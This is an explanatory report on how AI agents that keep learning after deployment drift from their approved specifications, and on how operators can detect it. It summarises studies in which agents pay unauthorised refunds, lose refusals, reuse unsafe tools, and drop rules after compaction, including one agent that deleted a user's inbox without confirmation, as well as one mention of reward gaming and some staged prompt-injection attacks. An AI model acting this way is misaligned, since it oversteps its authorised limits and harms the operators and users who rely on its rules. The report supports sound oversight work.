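# Detecting drift from original specifications in AI agents that keep learning after deployment

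## What is drift in an agent that keeps learning, and what is it measured against?

An AI agent is a language model (a neural network trained to produce text) together with the software that lets it use tools, keep memory and carry out tasks over many steps. Before a company deploys an agent, someone normally writes down what the agent may and may not do, tests it and approves it. Many agents keep changing after that. They write notes and read them in later sessions, they pick up new tools, and some have their weights (the numbers inside the model that training sets) updated from what happened in use. Continual learning means any lasting change to an agent from its own use.

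Drift is a lasting change in an agent's behaviour that nobody approved, measured against the agent's original specification. That specification is the written rules, goals and limits that the operator approved for the agent.

Take an invented refund assistant, which answers a shop's customers by chat. It can look up orders, pay out money and write notes for its own later use. Its rules allow a refund only when:

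- the customer asks for one;
- the customer shows proof of purchase; and
- a manager has approved it, if the amount is above $100.

After two months, the assistant starts offering money to customers who have only complained about a late parcel, although nobody has changed the rules. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) opens with nearly the same example, in which a service agent's memory links refunds with good feedback and the agent begins to offer refunds that customers have not requested.

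### The parts that can change

Shao and colleagues describe an agent by the components that can change in use:

θ = (M, mem, T, W)

M is the language model, mem is the memory, T is the set of tools, and W is the workflow, meaning the order of steps and, where several agents work together, how they divide the work. In the refund assistant, M is the model's weights, T is the order look-up and the payment function, and W is the routine of reading the message, checking the order, deciding and paying. Its mem is a memory store, meaning the text or records an agent writes in one session and reads in later ones. The harness is everything in the agent except the weights, including the prompts, memory system, tools, permissions and control code.

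Permissions fit the four letters a little awkwardly. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of agents that carry state from one session to the next, counts permissions, stored credentials and open commitments as lasting state alongside memory. This is reasonable because if the refund assistant kept a manager's approval code after the one refund it covered, later refunds above $100 could go through even if the memory store contained no misleading notes.

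The formalisation also has a rule for how the components change. The agent takes on a task and produces a trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₖ), the sequence of situations it met and actions it took. It then receives feedback r, either from outside (a customer's rating) or from an internal measure such as its own critique of the result. An update function f turns the old components into new ones:

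θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

Over a series of tasks this becomes θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ). In the shop, for example, a customer might complain that a parcel is late. The assistant checks the order, offers a $40 refund unasked and gets five stars. The harness prompts the model to write down a lesson from every highly rated chat, so it adds a note to the memory store that early refund offers improve ratings. M, T and W don't change, but mem is one line longer. The next chat starts from this updated state, so the assistant is somewhat more likely to offer another unasked refund, get another five stars and write a similar note.

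This loop distinguishes a memory that the agent rewrites from a fixed collection of documents that it only searches. A bad retrieval from a fixed collection spoils one answer, but Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* that errors in an evolving memory accumulate and persist.

In the formalisation, the designer aims to find the f that maximises the sum of u(τᵢ, rᵢ) over all tasks, where the utility u is typically a function of the agent's performance. The sum doesn't include the original specification. If u counts star ratings, an unrequested refund scores as well as a proper one, and probably better. A designer can add a penalty for broken rules, but somebody must then check each trajectory against the rules, which is the same problem as detecting drift.

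Shao and colleagues use "misevolution" to mean self-evolution that deviates in unintended ways and leads to undesirable or harmful results. Drift is slightly different because it is measured against the specification and the approval, whether or not it causes harm. A refund assistant that starts requiring a manager's approval for refunds above $50 has drifted, even if the shop loses nothing.

Learned corruption is a narrower term for drift caused by something false, harmful or misleading that the agent has absorbed, whether by accident or through an attacker. The note about early refund offers is an example, although the correlation it records may be real. Drift can also occur without learned corruption, for instance through compaction, in which the harness replaces a history that has grown too long with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue working. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview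 by the Agentic AI Foundation, calls the summary a "lossy boundary", meaning that details it omits may no longer reach the model and a mistaken conclusion can outlast the material behind it. If the summary drops the $100 limit and the harness never restores it, the assistant will pay out $250 without asking a manager, even though it has absorbed nothing false.

### Why an agent with fixed weights can still drift

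All of this can happen without retraining. A model with fixed weights is a fixed function from input text to the probabilities of what comes next, and the harness supplies much of that input. The probability of an action a, given a customer's message x, is P(a | x, mem, T, W; M). With M and x held constant, adding one note to mem can raise the probability of offering a refund. Any chatbot's answers change with its prompt in the same way, but here the agent wrote the note itself, and the note remains in later prompts. Shao and colleagues found that memory alone could produce misbehaviour without any update to the weights.

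Ding and colleagues explain why the usual safety argument fails for agents that keep state between tasks. They write that most agents have been built and evaluated as systems that reset after each task. The safety of such an agent can be judged one task at a time, since it behaves well if the prompt is clean and the tool calls are authorised. When state persists, a clean prompt does not guarantee much, because old records can affect new actions. In their examples, a stored preference fixes the default settings of a tool call, a skill distilled from one success is reused where it does not fit, and a summary written months ago overrides fresh evidence because the search ranks it higher.

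Much of the trouble concerns how much authority an agent's notes should have relative to its instructions. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code read one file of instructions written by people and another of notes written by the model, and AAIF warns that mixing the two can give a passing observation too much authority. A user who picks Python for one prototype has not stated a lasting preference. If a manager once waives the receipt for a regular customer, regulars still need receipts, but the model may treat a note about the exception much like a rule.

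Lam and colleagues describe two ways a memory store can go wrong without an attacker. In semantic drift, repeated summarising distorts a fact, so that "manager approved $120 for this order" becomes "managers approve about $120". In procedural drift, the agent reinforces a poor way of working, such as paying before checking the receipt. Both terms describe the contents of memory. The agent's behaviour drifts only if it retrieves the bad entry and acts on it. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) states more generally that poorly governed stores "tend to calcify early mistakes".

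### How common persistent memory is

*Agent memory* (Rijo, 2026) defines persistent memory as storage that keeps facts, preferences and past actions across separate sessions. The context window, which is the text a model can take in at one time, resets with each session. Nobody seems to have published a good count of the deployed agents that have persistent memory. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It recorded the memory design of 30 widely used agents as one of 45 fields of information, but its findings don't include a total for how many have persistent memory.

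Memory is now standard in consumer assistants. *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026) lists it in ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and Perplexity, with Claude's on by default on every personal plan, including the free one. In August, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions* that what Claude stores now carries over between ordinary chats and Cowork, a separate Anthropic product.

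Coding agents are more mixed, and the evidence on them is better because Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source ones for *Inside the Scaffold*. Five keep nothing between sessions, and four of those five exist mainly to run benchmarks. Most of the agents for interactive use keep something, but what they keep varies widely. Aider loads a settings file that the user wrote, so the agent can't use it to teach itself anything. OpenCode saves whole sessions so that users can resume them. In Cline and Gemini CLI, the model writes its own lasting instructions into files that the harness loads into later sessions. Codex CLI runs a background process that extracts memories from recent sessions and merges them, so the working model doesn't decide what to keep. In these last three agents, a bad lesson from one session can most clearly affect an unrelated task in a later one. The sample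 leaves out closed products, including Claude Code.

Ding and colleagues class a system as always-on if it keeps its identity across sessions, owns lasting state that it can change, and uses that state in later actions. The refund assistant qualifies from its first note. How often an agent runs matters little, since one that runs once a day can qualify, while one that runs all day but wipes its state between requests does not.

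### Four standards of comparison

Suppose that on day 60 the shop's manager finds the chat about the late parcel, in which the agent offered $40 without being asked. The manager can compare the chat with four things, depending on what the manager wants to know.

**The written specification.** The offer breaks the rule that the customer must ask for a refund. Only the specification can establish this for a situation that nobody tested beforehand. But it leaves some cases unclear, such as whether a bank statement is proof of purchase, or whether a customer who writes "this is worthless, I want nothing more to do with you" has asked for a refund. It also provides no evidence of how the assistant behaved in the past. If the assistant made such offers on its first day, the manager has found a fault that testing missed rather than drift.

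Drift can be measured against **the saved files of the approved version**. A line-by-line comparison with the current files shows what changed and, if the records are dated, when. The memory store was empty at approval and now holds 213 notes, including one from day 41 about early refund offers. This check can catch a bad note before it affects any customer, but it can't show which of the 213 notes matter. It is even weaker for weights, because the difference between two versions is a very long list of numbers that nobody can interpret. An operator who rents a model from a supplier usually has no weights to compare.

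Drift can be measured against a **baseline**, the recorded behaviour of the approved version. If the approved assistant handled 300 complaints about late parcels without offering money, and the current one does offer it, the assistant's behaviour has changed. But a baseline includes the approved version's mistakes, and it covers only the messages that arrived at the time. A frozen copy is a saved version of the approved agent that does not learn and that the operator can run again at any time. It avoids the second problem because it can also answer today's messages.

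**Known cases** are test situations for which someone has settled the right and wrong actions in advance. For example, a parcel is four days late, the order was worth $40, and the customer complains but requests nothing. The right action is to apologise and trace the parcel, and the wrong action is to offer money. The operator can run a clean-room test by giving such cases to a copy of the agent in an isolated environment and keeping nothing the copy learns there. The result is a count of right and wrong actions. The test covers only situations that someone thought to write down, so fifty cases about receipts would not show how the agent handles a late parcel.

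A finding of drift needs at least two of these standards, because it must show both that behaviour changed and that it changed in relation to the specification. If the frozen copy commits the same breach, the fault was there at approval. If behaviour has changed but still follows every rule, the shop may want to keep the change. The standards also help the manager choose a remedy. The manager could reset the assistant, returning all or part of it to its approved state, or choose a rollback to a later saved state believed to be sound. If the day-41 note was the cause, that state might be day 40, which would keep forty days of notes.

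### What drift is confused with

Four other things can produce the same first impression, a refund assistant that no longer does what it did.

| What happened | What the shop sees | What separates it from drift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The inputs changed | A storm delays deliveries, twice as many customers ask for refunds, and payments double | The frozen copy pays out just as much on the same messages |
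| Random variation between runs | The assistant skips the receipt check once, then gets the same message right twenty times | Over many runs, the current agent and the frozen copy err equally often |
| The supplier changed the model | One morning the assistant can no longer read photographed receipts | The frozen copy fails from the same morning |
| Wanted learning | The assistant learns that outlet receipts carry the order number on the back, and stops asking for a second photo | Somebody has to judge the change against the specification |

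Random variation is easy to underestimate. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can treat the same message differently on two runs. If the approved assistant wrongly skips the receipt check in 2% of runs, a batch of 50 new runs will contain three or more such errors about 8% of the time, even if the agent hasn't changed.

A supplier's change to the underlying model can be lasting, break the rules and lack the shop's approval, so under a literal reading of the definition it counts as drift. It should still be treated separately, because the agent did not learn it and clearing the memory store will not undo it. Such changes are likely to be common. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of their 30 agents rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, and that individual developers often control only some of the parts. Freezing a copy of such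 an agent freezes only its harness, which suggests making two comparisons. Running the current agent against the frozen copy on the same day isolates what the agent has learned, because both call the same supplier's model. Running the frozen copy against its own old baseline, on the same cases, reveals a change in the underlying model.

Wanted learning is the hardest to distinguish from drift, because people decide which changes to approve, and measuring an agent's behaviour can't show whether they approved one. The outlet receipts are an easy example because every rule still holds. Suppose instead that managers have accepted a bank statement as proof of purchase eleven times, and the assistant starts to accept bank statements without asking. The change is lasting, and it alters how a written rule applies. Whether it is drift depends on whether those eleven decisions amounted to approving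 a general practice, or whether the shop had already specified which changes the assistant could make itself.

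## How much do agents drift after deployment, and what causes it?

Nobody has measured how often deployed agents drift. Researchers have let agents learn in the laboratory, or given them memories the researchers wrote, and found that the agents' behaviour often changed a lot. Some of the largest changes came from remembered successes, which agents copy into situations where they don't fit, and from compaction, which can delete a rule the agent had been following.

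### Learning from remembered successes

Shao and colleagues ran the clearest before-and-after test, using a coding agent called SE-Agent with Qwen3-Coder-480B as its model. The agent worked on real software bugs from SWE-Bench Verified for three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts, while its weights stayed fixed. The researchers then put those strategies in its prompt and gave it RedCode-Gen, a set of requests to write harmful code.

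The agent refused 99.4% of the harmful requests before learning and 54.4% after. The attack success rate (the share of requests that got the harmful result) rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases after learning, the agent neither refused nor produced the harmful result.

The result is surprising because the strategies came from ordinary bug fixing. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience without examining it. That seems plausible, since a prompt full of advice on finishing coding tasks may make a harmful request look like another coding task. But the study compared an agent with memory to one without, so it can't separate the effect of the strategies' content from the effect of a longer prompt.

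Their next experiment is closer to the refund assistant. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback they had earned, followed by a new query. In a medical case where the history showed that reassurance had worked well, Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. Seven leading models made unsafe choices in 71.8% of cases on average, with GPT-5 doing best and Gemini 2.5 Pro worst. Without the histories, none of the models made an unsafe choice.

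The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the 71.8% measures how a misleading history affects a model, not how often an agent would build up such a history in use.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, ran the same 40-case design on 11 newer models for version 1.5 of their report. They also tried a safety reminder in the prompt. Averaging their published figures over the 11 models gives these rates of unsafe responses:

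| Domain | No memory | With memory | With memory and a reminder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medical | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Financial | 1% | 32% | 24% |

The effect still appears in a newer generation of models and is largest in customer service, where the shortcut includes offering unauthorised refunds. In sales, the models were already unsafe about half the time without any memory, compared with a baseline of zero in the earlier study, so less of the problem there is drift.

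Individual models differed widely from the averages. GPT-5.2 went from 0% to 100% in service and stayed at 0% in finance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 0% in all four domains, so a model can evidently read a misleading history without copying it. With about ten cases per domain, one case moves a model's score by about ten points. The only judge was an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas Shao and colleagues had also used a human judge.

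### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

Shao and colleagues also tracked safety over time, and the pattern depended on which component was changing.

Researchers studied drift caused by weight updates using Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding tasks and trains on its attempts to solve them. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and tested each model every ten steps on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Safety declined gradually throughout, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In a separate test, a computer-use agent that had trained on its own failures carried out harmful instructions it used to refuse and stopped avoiding phishing sites.

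To test the effect of memory, they simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B and gave the agent ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. They found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then adopted the rule of thumb that refunds earn high ratings.

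A likely reason for the difference is that each training step makes a small adjustment to weights that affect every answer, so the damage accumulates in small amounts. A note is either in the memory store or absent from it. Suppose the agent makes an unsafe choice with probability a when it hasn't retrieved the bad note and b when it has, and that it retrieves the note with probability q. Then:

P(unsafe) = q × b + (1 − q) × a

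For example, if a = 2% and b = 90%, the agent is unsafe 2% of the time before the note exists (q = 0). If it retrieves the new note for 95% of service queries, that rate rises to about 86%. Further notes of the same kind make retrieval even more likely.

I would not lean too hard on the contrast between the two patterns.

The researchers smoothed the training curves, which would flatten any sudden drop, and the memory result comes from a single simulated scenario tested with ten queries at a time. Still, a shop that tested its assistant at round 50 would have found no problem.

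### Tools and workflows

Reusing a saved tool can lead an agent into mistakes, just as reusing a note can. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive file into a folder, and the agent could write and save a small tool for it. The second task looked similar but carried a risk, such as an archive with a file path crafted to write outside the folder. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Sometimes the saved tool was flawed, and in other cases the tool was sound but the agent skipped a check while using it. The refund assistant could make the same mistake if it wrote a receipt reader for clean scans and later trusted it with doctored ones.

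The researchers also created 371 samples by hiding malicious code in eight popular GitHub projects, then asked agents to turn the projects into tools. Qwen3-235B, the most cautious of six models, refused 27 of the 371 (7.28%), and GPT-4o refused one. This failure to spot bad code leads to drift when the agent keeps the tool and goes on using it, but it isn't drift in itself, because the agent has the weakness from its first day. Newer models did little better. Liu and colleagues found that agents reused unsafe tools in 24% to 56% of cases, depending on the model, and adopted malicious projects in 82% to 95%.

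Workflows can drift too. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that searches for the sequence of steps with the best results, to improve an agent's score on ordinary coding problems over 20 rounds. Afterward, the agent's refusal rate on harmful requests had fallen from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate had risen from 54.4% to 83.1%. The winning workflow looked harmless because it only generated three answers and picked one. But the selection step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful.

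### How much the fixes recovered

Shao and colleagues tried a simple fix for each component.

| Component | Fix | Measure | Before the fix | After the fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory, coding agent | Tell the agent that memories are for reference only | Refusals | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory, coding agent | Same | Attack success | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory, 40 cases | Same | Unsafe choices | 71.8% | 51.4% |
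| Weights | Extra safety training | Safe responses | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Outside tools (Qwen3-235B) | Tell the agent to refuse unsafe projects | Refusals | 7.28% | 69.0% |
| Workflow | Add a safety instruction to the selection step | Attack success | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Every fix helped, but none was enough. The coding agent's refusal rate had fallen by 45 percentage points, and it recovered only 12.5. The instruction about outside tools worked best, perhaps because it gave the agent something specific to check when making a decision. The researchers also proposed scanning each tool an agent writes for flaws and having a second model check it again before reuse, but they didn't test this.

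The later results are less consistent. When Liu and colleagues added a security reminder, Claude Sonnet 4.5's adoption of malicious projects fell from 86% to 3%, but Kimi K2's fell only from 88% to 87%. Kimi K2's unsafe tool reuse rose from 40% to 52%, although that is a difference of only three cases in 25. Operators can't assume that a reminder that works on one model will work on another.

### Personal details that change unrelated tool calls

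The memories in those experiments recorded how an agent's past actions had turned out. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether harmless facts about a user's private life can also change what an agent does at work. Its benchmark, MEMDRIFT, has 105 scenarios, three for each combination of five traits (such as impatience, thrift and comfort with risk) and seven professional fields. In one scenario, the memory store records that the user skims novels. When the agent has to merge a large product catalogue into a live system, it sets the data validation to "quick" when it should be "comprehensive".

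The researchers ran each scenario with no memories, with neutral ones and with ones that reflected the trait. They then counted how many of the important settings flipped to a worse value compared with the run without memories:

degradation rate r = settings that flipped ÷ important settings

Drift is the rate with trait memories minus the rate with neutral ones. For GPT-5.4, drift was 0.50 − 0.07 = 0.43. Across eight models, the rate ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 with trait memories and from 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. The conference version of *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* covered seven models and used a judge's score from 1 to 5, so its figures aren't comparable with these.

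These results are worst cases by design, because an AI model rewrote each scenario over up to four attempts to produce as much drift as possible. Dabas and colleagues warn against treating them as a measure of how often drift occurs in deployment. Some of the drift also came from words shared between memories and scenarios, such as a memory containing "quick" and a tool with a "quick" setting. When the researchers moved memories to scenarios that shared no such words, 85% of the drift remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

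Researchers recorded how the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B shifted when an explicit instruction told the model to be, for example, hasty. Stored memories of a hasty user shifted the activity in the same direction. When the researchers pushed it in the opposite direction, the model returned to the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases. So the model seems to treat a fact about the user somewhat like an instruction. Memory software can make this worse because it often removes the personal context and stores the preference as a general instruction.

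Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories cut its degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33. A separate filter removed every misleading memory in MEMDRIFT, where private life and work never overlap. But the filter kept only 61% of the relevant memories in 50 harder cases that mixed relevant and irrelevant ones.

### Goal drift and inherited habits

An agent can also drift from its goal during one long task. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated stock portfolio with a goal such as minimising carbon emissions. The agents then saw news stories and emails that favoured the opposite goal, here profit, but did not order them to switch. If an agent put 80% of its budget into stocks that suited its goal in an undisturbed run and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2.

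When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. A prompt that told the agent this was its only goal reduced drift in every model. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Arike and colleagues also found evidence that agents become more likely to continue patterns in their history as that history grows longer.

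Those models are now old, and newer ones mostly pass the original test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found essentially no drift over 30 steps of the same pressure in any model except GPT-4o mini, the one older model tested. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, with its whole history in view, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting and generally made it worse. In a harder version, where the agent had to return to its main goal after 32 steps on a temporary one, only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero drift. Most of the others identified the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but failed to sell the wrong ones they already held.

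Ambiguous instructions caused some of this. GPT-5 mini followed the goal perfectly only when the prompt stated that the budget included existing holdings. A second simulation, in which agents ranked patients in an emergency room, suggested that inherited drift depends heavily on the setting.

These experiments took place within single sessions, so they show lasting drift only if the harness saves the history. But they are relevant to the common case where a company upgrades an agent's model and keeps its memory store. If the shop does this, the new model will read about dozens of unrequested refunds that the old one paid. It may copy them, even though it would have behaved well with an empty store. None of these studies tested whether models copy past behavior from notes rather than full transcripts.

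### How compaction loses a rule

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that most harnesses trigger compaction when the history fills 90% to 95% of the context window. Compaction summarizes the history, usually with the agent's own model. If the summary omits a detail about the agent's work, the agent can recover it by rereading its files, but it can't recover an omitted rule that existed only in the conversation.

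Salle and colleagues suggest that models leave constraints out of their summaries because they write down what they need to continue the task, and they can continue without the constraints, though not correctly. In their tests, the models dropped constraints even though the summarising prompt explicitly asked for them.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often agents break a rule after compaction. In each of nine tasks, an agent received a rule, did unrelated work and then got a request that would break the rule. While the rule was in view, none of the seven models broke it. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs overall. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5 and zero for GLM-5.1. One of the rules was a $100 spending limit, much like the refund assistant's, and violations of it rose by 43 percentage points.

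There is strong evidence that agents break rules because their summaries omit those rules. Agents never broke the rule in the 90 runs where the summary kept it, but broke it in 38% of the 315 runs where it was missing, though these counts include runs with deliberate interference. Swapping summaries between models supports the same conclusion, since GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports the same pattern, with a loss-of-control rate of 0% when compaction kept the constraints and 87% when it omitted them.

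Violations rose by 50 points for company rules, such as the spending limit, and by 6 points for general safety norms, such as not deleting a live database. Models learn the general norms in training and don't need a prompt to follow them. All three of the refund assistant's rules are company rules, and a model has no reason to know from training that this shop requires a manager's approval above $100.

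Repeated compaction makes the loss worse, because each summary draws on the one before. Chen's violation rate reached 78% after four rounds. Salle and colleagues followed three rules against cheating in a long programming task, and on average about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Their agents had started cheating before the first compaction, however, so the lost rules didn't explain it. (AgingBench, a separate benchmark, looks at memory decay more broadly.)

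How often summaries drop a rule depends heavily on the set-up. Chen deliberately made the summaries short, and the rule survived 88% of the time with a 300-word limit and 23% with a 15-word limit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found that summaries kept only 17% of user constraints on average. But they mostly tested open-weight models, and they usually placed one short instruction at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material.

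They also ran a simulated inbox test, in which the user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. Compaction removed the instruction in 75 sessions, and 28 of those (37%) ended in deletions, which is very close to Chen's figure. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so this fairly weak model didn't always follow the instruction even when it was visible.

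Keeping rules out of the text that gets summarised works much better than trying to improve the summaries. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in a system message (the operator's standing instructions) that the harness preserved. Violations rose 50 points when the rule was in a user's instruction and 45 points when it was in a memory entry. Copying the rule back in after each compaction also brought violations to zero and added only about 47 tokens. Wang and colleagues had a small model collect constraints from the user's messages in a separate list, which kept more than 90% of them.

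A system that collects rules automatically must first recognise them. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) notes that pattern matching has trouble finding rules phrased as plain statements. For example, "Refunds above $100 have a manager's approval" reads like a description of the shop, while "never refund more than $100 without approval" is clearly a rule.

### Evidence from real use

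The best data from real use concern compaction. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction in 44 coding sessions with Claude Code. The next summaries dropped 19% of them, or 24.5% according to a different AI judge. They dropped only 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The overall loss was much lower than in Wang and colleagues' tests, partly because over a third of the constraints were about what to build. The refund assistant's rules are mostly of the kinds that were dropped most often. The researchers looked only at the summaries, so it's unknown how often the agents went on to break a dropped constraint.

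Failures also happen outside the laboratory. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, wrote on X that her OpenClaw agent had deleted her inbox after she told it to confirm before acting. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer. Wang and colleagues modelled their inbox test on this incident. At least one developer has also seen a model learn to game its reward during retraining from live use. There is no count of the agents that ran without trouble, so these cases don't show how common such failures are.

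One experiment in a live setting found that drift improved resistance to attacks. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite their own instruction files. The researchers then gave one of the rewritten files to four models and tried 30 staged attacks that hid instructions in web pages. Fewer attacks succeeded against each model, with the number falling from 16 to 10 for Qwen3-32B and from 11 to 10 for Qwen3-235B. The change still counts as drift because nobody had approved the new instructions. It probably happened because the agents had read a lot of security advice, since about a quarter of the posts the researchers sampled discussed safety or attacks. A forum with different posts might have had the opposite effect, and attackers can plant false or harmful material for an agent to remember.

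## How can current behaviour be compared with the original specification?

An operator can look for drift while the agent keeps serving customers. The least demanding methods compare files or search logs, and the most demanding one examines the numbers inside the model. Only the methods that check the agent's actions compare its behaviour directly with the written specification. The others compare the agent with an earlier version of itself, or one text with another, so a person still has to relate the results to the specification.

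### Comparing files

The simplest check uses a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character in the file almost certainly changes the hash. The operator can store the hashes of the approved prompts, tool code and permissions, and recompute them every hour, which takes very little computing power. When a hash differs, a line-by-line comparison (a "diff") shows what changed.

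The Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance page *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* gives typical examples of configuration drift: a manual tweak in one environment, a safety setting changed during an incident, and an experimental override that nobody reverted. It recommends keeping prompts and tool permissions in a versioned store, requiring sign-off for changes, and comparing snapshots with an approved version on a schedule, since some differences build up over months. AWS warns that a company that keeps its baseline in a wiki or a command history has nothing to compare against.

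Hash checks work well for files that should never change. The refund assistant's memory store changes after most chats, so a hash check would raise an alarm every day. A diff is more useful for the memory store because a person can read the new notes, but a reviewer could mistake the day-41 note about early refund offers for harmless business advice. Permissions are easier to review, because if a manager's approval code is still stored after the refund it covered, the diff shows a line that shouldn't exist.

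Compaction can remove a rule from the agent's prompt while leaving every file intact. To catch this, the harness can save each full prompt it sends to the model, and a program can search each prompt for the exact wording of the three refund rules. This would reveal a missing rule before the assistant breaks it.

### Turning rules into checks on logged actions

An agent's log is the harness's record of every message, tool call and result. If the rules are precise enough, a program can test each logged payment p against them:

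allowed(p) = asked(p) and proof(p) and (amount(p) ≤ $100 or approved(p))

Each part needs a definition in terms of the log, and the definitions take more care than the formula.

| Condition | What the program looks for | What can defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The customer asked | A refund request from the customer, earlier than any mention of a refund by the assistant | "This is worthless, I want nothing more to do with you" |
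| Proof of purchase | A receipt whose order number and price match the order | A doctored receipt, or a bank statement |
| Approval above $100 | The total paid on the order and, if it exceeds $100, an earlier approval from a manager's account for this order and amount | A manager who approves everything |

Checking the third condition requires no judgement, but the program has to add up all payments on an order. Otherwise, the assistant could pay $250 in three parts of about $83 without triggering the check.

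To detect the drift in this example, a program testing the first condition has to check who raised the refund first. If it only searches for a customer's request before the payment, it will miss cases where the assistant offers $40 for a late parcel and the customer answers "yes please", because it will count that answer as a request. It has to look at offers as well as payments, because some customers will decline.

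Checks on payments also miss drift towards strictness. If the assistant starts asking for a manager's approval above $50, when the specification sets a higher limit, it makes no forbidden payment. The operator would notice the change only by counting approval requests for amounts below the specified limit.

Rule checks can cover every logged action rather than a sample, and they work in situations that nobody tested beforehand. Running the same checks on logs from the first weeks after deployment will usually show whether a breach is new.

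Some rules are hard to check this way. Suppose the shop adds a fourth rule, "be reasonable with loyal customers". No entry in the log records whether an action was reasonable, and two managers could disagree about waiving the receipt for someone who has shopped there for ten years. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) found similar wording in the principles that developers use to train models, such as an instruction to choose the "most worthwhile" response. Even "minimize harm" could refer only to physical injury, or it could include hurt feelings. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 was operating a lift under Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm, and it locked a couple inside to protect them from an epidemic.

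The shop could rewrite the rule so that a program can check it, for instance by letting customers of more than five years show a bank statement instead of a receipt. He et al. tested this kind of rewriting on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations, and it made a panel of AI judges agree more often about whether a response complied.

### Using a model as the judge

When a rule can't be written as code, the usual substitute is an AI judge, a model that receives the rule and the conversation and decides whether the agent complied. The best evidence on how well this works comes from audits that compare AI developers' models with the developers' published specifications. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should report such results themselves.

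*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) audited 16 models with 2,360 test prompts. In its main measure, each company's model judged its own responses against that company's rules. Anthropic's models complied in 81.6% of cases, OpenAI's in 75.9% and Google's in 64%. The researchers chose prompts to draw out both good and bad responses, so these figures aren't rates of compliance in ordinary use.

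Some of the failures resulted from the specification rather than the models. OpenAI's rule on preventing imminent harm requires a disclaimer and generic advice. The judges marked several models non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR (emergency chest compressions), although CPR could save the person's life. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the wording of the rule. A drift monitor that used such a rule would raise an alarm if an agent became more helpful in an emergency.

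OpenAI has since published its own audit, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which used 596 prompts to test 225 clauses of the company's specification. GPT-4o complied with 72%, GPT-5 Thinking with 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking with 87%. Guo and Wolfe gave the judge a short note with each prompt on what compliance meant. They write that the specification should in theory be enough, but the notes made the grading more accurate. Part of the gap between older and newer models arose because the specification had changed since the older ones were trained. An operator who edits the rules after approval has the same problem, and should keep the approved text to measure against. The audit doesn't yet cover agents that use tools.

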